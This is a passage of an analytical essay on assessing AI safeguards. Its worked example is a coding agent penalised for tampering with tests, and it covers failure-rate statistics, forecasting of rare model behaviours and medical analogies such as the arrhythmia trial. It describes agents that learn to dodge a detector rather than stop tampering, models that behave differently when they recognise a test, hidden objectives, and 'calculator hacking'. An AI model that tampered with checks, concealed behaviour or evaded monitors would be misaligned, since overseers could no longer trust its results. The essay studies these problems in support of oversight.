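3. The penalty costs more than tampering earns, so training weakens whatever in the model led to it.
4. Training weakens the tendency to tamper in general, and not only the tendency to tamper in ways that the detector notices.
5. The change lasts when customers use the agent on unfamiliar software with no detector running.

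At step 4, learning not to tamper and learning not to be caught lead to different behavior. Suppose the agent faces a task it could solve honestly half the time. It could delete the failing test, which the detector flags 95% of the time. It could also change a settings file to make the test program skip that test, which the detector flags only 10% of the time. If a pass adds 1 point and a flag subtracts 2, the agent's average scores are as follows.

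| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Deletes the failing test | 100% | 95% | −0.9 |
| Changes the settings file | 100% | 10% | 0.8 |

These scores push the agent away from deleting tests and towards changing settings. The developer would see the number of flags drop sharply and might think the agent had become honest.

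A heavier penalty helps up to a point. Let q be the chance that honest work passes, p the chance that the detector flags the tampering, f the chance that it wrongly flags honest work, and c the penalty. Honest work scores higher on average if q − fc is greater than 1 − pc. When p is greater than f, this means

$$c > \frac{1-q}{p-f}$$

For the settings trick, the penalty must be more than 5 points if the detector has no false alarms, and more than 10 if it also flags 5% of honest work. If the detector flags the trick no more often than it flags honest work, no penalty is large enough.

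The calculation shows what the training rewards, which may differ from what the agent learns. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never discovers the settings trick won't learn it. The developer might also argue that "leave the tests alone" is a simpler rule than "leave the tests alone when the detector would notice", so the agent is somewhat more likely to learn it. A breaker would answer that once the agent has found the exception, training rewards it for using that exception on every hard task.

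A perfect detector would not be enough either. One agent might respond to a failed test by looking for the fault in its own program, while another first works out whether anyone is checking and tampers only if nobody is. Someone is always checking during training, so the two agents behave identically and get the same score. They would differ only after release, when nobody may be checking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent.

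The developer should therefore write a training goal that excludes the agent that checks for observers. "An agent that doesn't tamper with tests" fits both agents until release. A better goal is "an agent that looks for the fault in its own program when a test fails, and whose response doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking." This fits only the honest agent and gives researchers something definite to look for in a trained model.

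Hubinger's question about small errors also applies here. If step 1 fails because the agent hardly ever tampers, the developer has wasted some effort, but if step 4 fails, the developer may be worse off than before, because the crude tampering at least gave a visible warning. The harm might also spread beyond tests. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that training environments used for production models have led to severe misalignment when the models exploited faults in their rewards.

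### Putting odds on the steps

A natural next move is to estimate the chance that each step holds and multiply the results. If each of the five steps has a 0.9 chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all do is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A plan whose steps are each likely to work may still have little better than an even chance of succeeding, though it is easy to miscalculate that chance.

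People usually estimate each step separately, without supposing that the earlier ones hold, and steps often succeed or fail for the same reason. If each of the five steps is given a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two steps ever fail at once, to 0.9, if they always hold or fail together. In the tampering example, an agent that is very good at software might both evade the detector and recognise when it is out of training, so steps 2, 4 and 5 would tend to fail together.

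The product also depends on how many steps the author divides the route into. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.35, but describing a safeguard in more steps does not make it less reliable. When an author splits a step in two, each half should get a higher probability than the original step had. People often forget to raise it, which makes the product too low, while leaving out a doubtful step makes the product too high.

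Even a correct product gives only the chance that events follow the written route, and a safe outcome may come about in another way. Customers might lock their test files, or have a programmer review every change. If the route has a 0.59 chance of holding, and these other protections would prevent harm in 70% of the cases where it fails, the chance of a safe outcome is

$$0.59 + 0.41 \times 0.7 \approx 0.88$$

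The 70% figure is also uncertain, because an agent that has learned to evade the detector may be good at evading a reviewer too.

The odds are more useful for comparing steps than for judging the whole proposal. Suppose the developer gives the five steps odds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. The product is about 0.32. Making step 1 certain would raise it only to 0.34, while raising step 4 from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring it to 0.52. The figures are guesses, but they are a good reason for the developer to work on step 4 first.

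### Asking for detail too early

New ideas are usually vague, so an author who has to explain every step at the start may give up on one that would have worked. Others may fill the gaps with guesses and produce an account that is complete but wrong, like Watson's account of holes in RNA.

A requirement can also turn into a formality. The *Notes* discuss the suggestion that every AI project, down to an ordinary conference paper, might include a training story. They raise the worry that people, who train their models before writing the paper, might not think the story through until after training. People might also come to see it as a hassle and ignore it even when it mattered. Nudges are especially hard to argue for in advance. For example, an argument that training favours simple solutions has to be right before training starts, and it provides no way to check during training whether the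 right model is emerging.

Some people would therefore rather experiment first and explain later. The developer could try the penalty on a small agent this week and might learn more than from a month of argument. Experience with real models can also show whether an argument holds up. Some people worried that a model trained only to make predictions might become a planner itself if it had to predict people's plans. Some researchers argued at the time that training on prediction alone should produce only a predictor. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that argument has held through substantial scaling, though this may still change.

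That is a strong case for trying a safeguard early when a trial takes little effort and a failure would do no harm. But the developer has to know what to measure. A developer who hasn't distinguished "doesn't tamper" from "doesn't get caught" would count the detector's flags, see them fall and stop there. One who spends an afternoon writing out the five steps will see that the experiment needs a separate, hidden check for tampering. For most safeguards on present-day models, a rough outline of the steps followed quickly by an experiment seems better than either a polished theory or an experiment with no theory.

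The case for working out a safeguard in theory first is stronger when testing it would come too late. Christiano and colleagues think that some failures may be hard to study until AI systems are capable enough for those failures to be dangerous. They still expect to need experiments eventually, and they don't claim that their method is necessary for making powerful AI safe.

### What to ask of a young proposal

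It is fair to ask for one buildable version of a new idea, even if its author has many others in mind. The contest accepted loose ideas that came with one such version, although a winning strategy also had to survive every counterexample already described. The author should also mark any step that nobody can yet explain, as Zamecnik did by leaving an obvious gap in his diagram of protein-making. For a training method, the author should describe the most plausible bad model that would pass the same training, and give any reason to expect a good model instead. Someone asking for research money can say they don't know of a reason yet, but that answer isn't acceptable in a request to release the model.

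For research that doesn't aim at a complete safeguard, the *Distillation* proposes a "contribution story", in which researchers say which part of a training story their work would improve and how much the value of that work depends on the rest of the story. For example, better tools for inspecting models could help developers notice early signs of deception during training. Researchers should also say whether the work might make AI more capable in dangerous ways.

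It isn't fair to expect an early proposal to include a defence against every imaginable case, or a description of weights that no training run has produced yet. But calling a proposal too vague is a weak criticism unless the critic has tried to describe how the safeguard could fail. A critic who has tried, and found that whether it fails depends on a missing detail, can ask for that detail.

The developer with the coding agent could meet these demands in half a page. The developer might plan to train a small agent on a few hundred programming tasks, with a penalty of 6 points for each flag. The plan would describe both the agent the developer wants and one that only avoids the detector, and admit that there is no good reason yet to expect the first. A hidden check would count the tampering it found but never affect the agent's score, so training could not teach the agent to evade it. The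 developer would promise to drop the penalty if flags fell but the hidden check found as much tampering as before.

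## What test results can establish without an explanation

Suppose the developer trains the coding agent and gives it 300 new tasks, and the hidden check finds no tampering in any of them. The developer still can't explain what the agent learned, but the results rule out failure rates above a limit that the developer can easily calculate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

If the agent tampers with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks, the chance of n tasks without tampering is $(1-p)^n$. The higher p is, the more luck a clean record would need. By convention, statisticians look for the p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

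$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When p is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the agent completes 300 tasks without tampering, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it tampers on fewer than 1% of tasks like these, meaning that a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. A single case of tampering would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%.

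Testers need more trials to support a claim of a lower failure rate. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million clean trials. If people then use the system 10 million times a day, a rate of one in a million still allows ten failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model at this scale.

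### Very low failure rates

Civil aviation faced this problem long before AI companies did. The figure most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a piece of software meets the figure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

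In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait to see a single failure. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. With ten thousand copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

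Testers usually fix the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli projected the resulting improvement forward using data on six programs. They assumed that each fix would keep cutting the failure rate by the same factor. By this projection, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would by itself take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so the ones left rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

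Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. AI developers have some of this advantage, since they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a large company can afford 3 million short conversations. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. They think the question then becomes whether testers can trust the testing software and whatever judges the results.

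When a language model is tested, the judge is usually another model, which can miss failures. If the judge detects only a fraction s of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so a judge that misses half of them doubles it. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### What a clean record says about the future

Someone deciding whether to switch a system on may care less about the worst rate that fits the record than about how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from what an observer believed before the test and updates it on the results. If the observer begins with no idea of the failure rate, and the system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

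$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours, a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand, and a 9% chance of getting through the next ten thousand. If we count uses instead of hours, a model that has passed 3 million trials without a failure and is then used 10 million times a day has about a 23% chance of getting through its first day without one.

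Littlewood and Strigini accept that "no idea" is open to dispute, since mathematicians can represent ignorance in more than one way and people who build a system usually know something about it. But they say that only a strong belief held before the test, not such quibbles, could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an observer tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The observer must essentially have believed in the million hours before the test began.

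Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation, and knowing how a system works can be one. We don't need 3 million trials to know that a computer with no network connection can't send an email. A record of past success is a weaker foundation than it looks. If a method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A safeguard that worked on ten earlier models would have an 11 in 12 chance of working on the next one, and only if the next model resembles the others.

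### How AI systems break the assumptions

These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use, that the system doesn't change, that nobody chooses inputs to make it fail, and that it behaves the same way when tested as it does elsewhere. An aircraft's flight computer comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a chatbot on the public internet can violate all four.

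*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an innocent change of wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. It estimates that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gives a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" less than once in a million attempts, but to "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" 19% of the time. Another AI model wrote the second question as a plain paraphrase, without trying to trick Phi-4, though it was the worst of 25 paraphrases. A tester could try the original wording 100,000 times, very probably see no harmful answer, and still know almost nothing about the paraphrase. Asking many questions once each can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely reply. With 10,000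 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

A clean test record is evidence about the version that was tested, and an update can weaken that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and that nobody can bound how much worse a bad fix makes things. They add that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. Companies retrain their AI models and rewrite the models' instructions far more often than aircraft makers change flight software. Much of the old record may still apply to the new version, but someone has to give a reason for thinking so.

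An adversary makes the calculation less reliable than an update does, because the 3/n limit applies to the average failure rate on random inputs, and an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose one prompt in 10 million always gets round a safeguard. Three million random tests would miss all such prompts about 74% of the time, and the tester would then report a failure rate below one in a million. That report would be true until somebody found one of the prompts and posted it online, after which the safeguard would fail for anyone who copied it.

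The assumption that the system behaves normally during testing is the one most specific to AI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector built from GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference this well could behave differently in real use.

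### Hidden and absent properties

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property, when the system could hide that property. Their example is a hidden objective. A model that could always tell when it was being tested, and hid such an objective each time, would produce the same test results as a model that never had one.

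Bayes' rule shows exactly what goes wrong. The odds that the model is hiding something, after a clean record, are

$$\frac{P(\text{hides} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{lacks} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{hides})}{P(\text{lacks})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{hides})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{lacks})}$$

A model that hides its tampering perfectly and an innocent model are both certain to produce a clean record, so a clean record doesn't change the odds between them, whether it covers 300 tests or 300 million. An agent that tampers openly on 1% of tasks has only about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, so such a run cuts the odds that the model is this kind of agent rather than an innocent one by a factor of about twenty.

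The argument holds only if the model hides the property perfectly. A model that reveals it in one test in a thousand has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000 tests. The argument also doesn't show that hiding is likely. Someone who had good reason before the tests to put the odds at a million to one against hiding can keep those odds afterwards. But that reason has to come from outside the test results, such as knowing that the model is too weak to recognise a test or that nothing in its training would have rewarded concealment.

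Looking inside the model does not necessarily settle the question either. Seth and Sankarapu say that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for more ordinary claims, such as limits on demographic bias. Barez and colleagues are also concerned with the sophisticated cases, and say that standard behavioural measures, including attacks by testers who try to provoke failures, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping aims of its own.

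### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

People who rely on results have a good reply to at least part of this. The 3/n rule counts each test as a pass or a fail and discards any other information, including how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the Quebec research institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley, presents a method for using that information.

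They begin with what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time a tester tries it may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities carry much of the risk, and as the number of queries grows, so does the largest probability among them. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that its tail often follows

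$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. In 10,000 queries, the riskiest should have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460. In 100,000 queries it should be about 1 in 60, so a developer would have good reason to expect a harmful answer even without ever having seen one.

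Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the chance that the model would give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also had some success forecasting whether a change of instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

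A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but it is much better than knowing only that 900 queries produced no failure. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the same curve to continue to billions of queries, but they have not shown this. They also assumed that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and they did not study adversaries who adapt to the model's replies.

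Later work has focused on measuring small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from forecasting, which is better suited to anticipating when rare failures will emerge as use grows. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect those answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which 500 ordinary samples would probably have missed. The method requires access to the model's weights.

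In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's replies. They keep the prompts that produced the worst replies, search for variations that produce replies at least as bad, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining replies are as bad as the worst one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they have tested the method only on replies that are too long or repetitive, using artificial prompts, and they say the results do not estimate how often these faults occur in real use.

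Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the tests closest to real use. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the new model's release, they compared the rates they had forecast with its actual behaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

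The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between their simulation and the real service, which engineers can reduce. They also concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million.

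These methods detect rare behaviour much better than concealed behaviour. Jones's curve depends on near misses, and a model that completely conceals a behaviour under test produces none. Replaying real conversations works better against concealment because the model has few clues that it's being tested. The GPT-5.2 detector classified replayed conversations as tests no more than 2.6 times as often as real ones. A model would still pass if its concealed behaviour were triggered only by something absent from old conversations, such as access to a new tool.

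### When results are enough

Before January 1990, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Littlewood and Strigini cite their software as a complex system whose reliability people knew from the record of many copies in use. The switches carried calls all day, so failures had many chances to appear. A dead line was obvious, and a few minutes without service seldom did serious harm. On 15 January 1990, a large part of the long-distance network went down for hours. Engineers traced the fault to a software update from the month before, which the earlier record did not cover.

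An AI system can meet the same conditions. At 10 million uses a day, a model accumulates 3 million trials in about seven hours, and a failure that happens once in a million uses will probably appear on the first day, though this helps only if somebody notices it. Calculator hacking, at 35 cases per 100,000 uses, would occur about 3,500 times a day. Each case does little damage, and a company that looks for them can count them, change the model and count again without knowing what in the model causes them.

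A gradual release can keep the harm small while evidence accumulates. If a company gives a new model to 1% of its users, and they use it 100,000 times a day, it will have 3 million trials after a month. A one-in-a-million failure would happen about three times in that month, compared with ten times a day under a full release. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might face looser requirements early in their working lives, with the decision openly treated as one about what risk society accepts. Test results may also be enough where the present alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, since human surgeons are known to make mistakes fairly often. If surgeons seriously injured one patient in a hundred, about 300 robotic operations without such an injury would be good evidence that the robot was safer, provided the patients were similar.

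The company with the monitor could rely on results alone if the monitor's job were to block insults. Insults are common, users complain about them, a missed one does limited harm, and the company can repeat the count after each update. Results alone are not enough for a monitor meant to stop the model from helping someone make a biological weapon, because serious attempts are rare and the people making them will look for wordings that nobody has tested. If an attempt succeeds, the company may not find out until people fall ill.

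## How medicine weighs results against mechanisms

Drug regulators often have to decide whether to approve a drug that nobody can fully explain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug only on "substantial evidence" that it works, which by law means evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for drug companies, explains that controls separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. FDA therefore asks for difference-making evidence. The company must also show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the company doesn't have to know how the drug works. Under labelling rules in the eCFR, the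 online edition of US federal regulations, a company that doesn't know a drug's mode of action must say so on the label.

Doctors treat mania with lithium, though researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and the FDA approved it in 1970. Cade had come across the effect by injecting guinea pigs with lithium salts while pursuing a mistaken theory about toxins in urine. A useful dose is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors regularly measure the level in patients' blood. They can keep doses safe without knowing the mechanism because they know from experience which levels are dangerous.

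Most new drugs are better understood than lithium. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, sorted new drugs approved from 2013 to 2023 by mechanism. They classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs that the FDA approved (8%) and 12 of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved (3%). But their categories are broad. The largest is "enzyme inhibitors", and someone may know which enzyme a drug blocks without knowing why blocking it makes patients better.

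### What a known mechanism is worth

FDA does not ignore mechanisms. It uses them to judge how likely a drug was to work before the trial began, which affects how far anyone should trust a good result. Let π be that earlier probability, α the chance that a useless drug gets a positive result by luck, and w the chance that a working drug gets one. The chance that a drug with a positive result is useless is

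$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + w\pi}$$

The usual threshold for a positive trial result gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Suppose a drug that works has a 90% chance. If half of the drugs tested work, only 2.7% of the positive results come from useless drugs. If one in twenty works, 35% do. A company could reduce that share to about 2% by using a threshold that a useless drug has only a 0.1% chance of passing, but it would need a much larger trial. The FDA therefore warns that the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood.

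In 2001, the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici published an extreme case of a positive result without a plausible mechanism. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been hospitalized with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, randomly split them into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because no known mechanism would allow it.

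A well-understood mechanism can also reduce the number of trials a company needs. The FDA may accept one good trial with confirming evidence from another source. For some serious diseases, that evidence can be mechanistic if researchers understand the disease well and have shown that the drug acts directly on its main cause. The FDA gives the example of a drug that corrects the single faulty gene or enzyme causing a disease.

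Companies also rely on mechanisms when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict how patients will fare. For example, they may measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live, which can make a trial shorter or smaller. The FDA asks for scientific evidence connecting the drug's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients, partly because doctors have made serious mistakes about such connections.

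### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By the 1980s cardiologists had a convincing explanation for why some people who survive a heart attack die suddenly months later. The attack damages muscle in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and damaged muscle tends to produce extra, early beats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat at the wrong moment could set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed extra beats, so it seemed they should prevent deaths.

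Earlier studies of this idea had been too small to settle it. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began a larger trial in June 1987. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) describes patients with few or no symptoms who had at least six extra beats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient. If a drug suppressed the extra beats, the patient was randomly given either that drug or a placebo, and neither patient nor doctor knew which. The investigators had therefore confirmed the first step of the causal route, that the drug suppressed extra beats, in everyone they randomised.

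Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many of the treated patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final number of deaths after an average of ten months, and Wiki Journal Club gives the death rates for particular causes.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
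| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Death or cardiac arrest from an irregular rhythm | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Death from shock after another heart attack | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular rhythm. The investigators went on testing moricizine, but too many patients taking it died of cardiac causes in the first two weeks, and that trial also ended early.

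Doctors wrongly concluded that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, because the drugs did suppress them and untreated patients with fewer extra beats did die less often. But damaged muscle may produce both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the cause of the fatal rhythms in place. That would explain why the drugs failed to help. To kill people, they must also have been doing something else. The investigators' full report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), states that the mechanism was unknown. Most cardiologists have since favoured the explanation that the drugs block the heart's sodium channels and slow its electrical signals, and that in muscle short of blood a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm.

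A doctor watching individual patients would have seen the extra beats disappear, with little warning that a patient might die. Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were equally common in both groups. The developer who counts a coding agent's flags could be misled in the same way, since training can reduce the flags without reducing the tampering.

Regulators still disagree about surrogates. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped both large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses of them gave inconsistent results. Lau and Seifert report that the EMA refused the drug, partly because it saw too little evidence that clearing amyloid helps patients. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024 without completing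 the trial that was supposed to establish whether it helps patients.

### Scurvy and childbed fever

The arrhythmia trial is a strong argument for giving results more weight than mechanisms, but the history of scurvy suggests that results can lose their value when nobody knows what produced them.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered far faster than the rest, and one was fit for duty within six days. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet in the 1790s, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many people believed the juice worked because it was acidic. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies, which were at least as acidic. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, and the lime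 juice had much less of it, especially after long storage and processing.

The mistake went unnoticed for years because steamships had shortened voyages. Then scurvy disabled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. An official inquiry blamed its commander for sending sledging parties out without lime juice, although the crews had been drinking it on board during the winter. Some doctors began to doubt that fruit juice had ever worked and attributed scurvy to tainted meat. Around 1918, researchers tested lemon and lime juice on animals and found lime only about a quarter as effective.

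The navy had used lemons successfully for decades while wrongly believing that their acid made them work, and it got into trouble when it relied on that belief to switch to limes. A trial comparing the two fruits would have prevented the mistake, so someone who trusts results can fairly blame the lack of one. But nobody saw a need for a trial, because the acid theory implied that the fruits were equivalent. Lind's own experiment had already given reason to doubt that theory, since the pairs of sailors he treated with vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid did not recover as the citrus pair did.

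In Vienna in the 1840s, doctors made the opposite mistake. The city's General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students staffed the first, and midwives the second. In 1846, 11% of mothers died in the first clinic and under 3% in the second, mostly from childbed fever. The following year, a colleague of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis died of a very similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something on their hands from corpses to mothers, and he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. By 1848 the death rate in the first clinic had fallen to 1.3%, about the same as in the second.

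Many doctors still rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. They generally thought that childbed fever had several causes, such as bad air, and he could not show them his "cadaverous particles" or explain how such a tiny amount could kill. It also hurt his case that he was telling doctors they had killed their patients, published no full account until 1861, and insulted his critics. Germ theory later supplied the mechanism, but for years doctors who demanded an acceptable one went on infecting women they could have protected by washing their hands in chlorine solution.

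### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A statistical link may come from bias or a hidden common cause, but this is less likely if researchers can trace the steps from the supposed cause to the effect. A real mechanism may have no overall effect because another process cancels it, which only a comparison of outcomes would reveal.

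Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objects that doctors have established many treatments on results alone. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. He adds that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, as it was with the arrhythmia drugs. Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms if it covers every step from the treatment to its effect on the patient and allows for the body's complexity, but he thinks it seldom does.

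Other critics cite smoking. In the 1950s, epidemiologists had persuasive evidence that it caused lung cancer but knew little about how. Defenders of the thesis reply that some evidence of a mechanism existed, because researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting tar on the animals' skin.

Much of this dispute depends on how detailed "evidence of a mechanism" must be. If researchers only need reason to believe that some mechanism exists, several good trials can provide it by ruling out bias and chance. Aspirin and lithium then satisfy the thesis, but so would almost any well-tested treatment. If researchers need to know the mechanism's main steps, the thesis is stricter than regulators are, and following it would have kept lithium from patients who needed it. The weaker version is more believable, and it still explains why Leibovici's result convinced so few people.

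Knowing how a treatment works matters more when doctors want to apply a trial's result to people or treatments that the trial did not include. The FDA sometimes approves a drug for children based on trials in adults, if there is evidence that the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. The Royal Navy needed similar evidence about how lemons prevent scurvy when it replaced them with limes, which contain less vitamin C.

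### Treatments for a single patient

Some diseases are so rare that nobody can run an ordinary trial. A baby known as K.J. was born with a severe deficiency of carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1, an enzyme the body needs to remove ammonia. In 2025 his doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his mutation. FDA allowed it under an application for a single patient (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies*, 2025). In November 2025 two of the agency's leaders used his case to propose a way for such therapies to reach the market (Prasad and Makary, *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, 2025).

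FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that this does not create a new kind of approval or lower the legal standard. In its announcement, FDA lists what a company should do when it cannot run a randomised trial:

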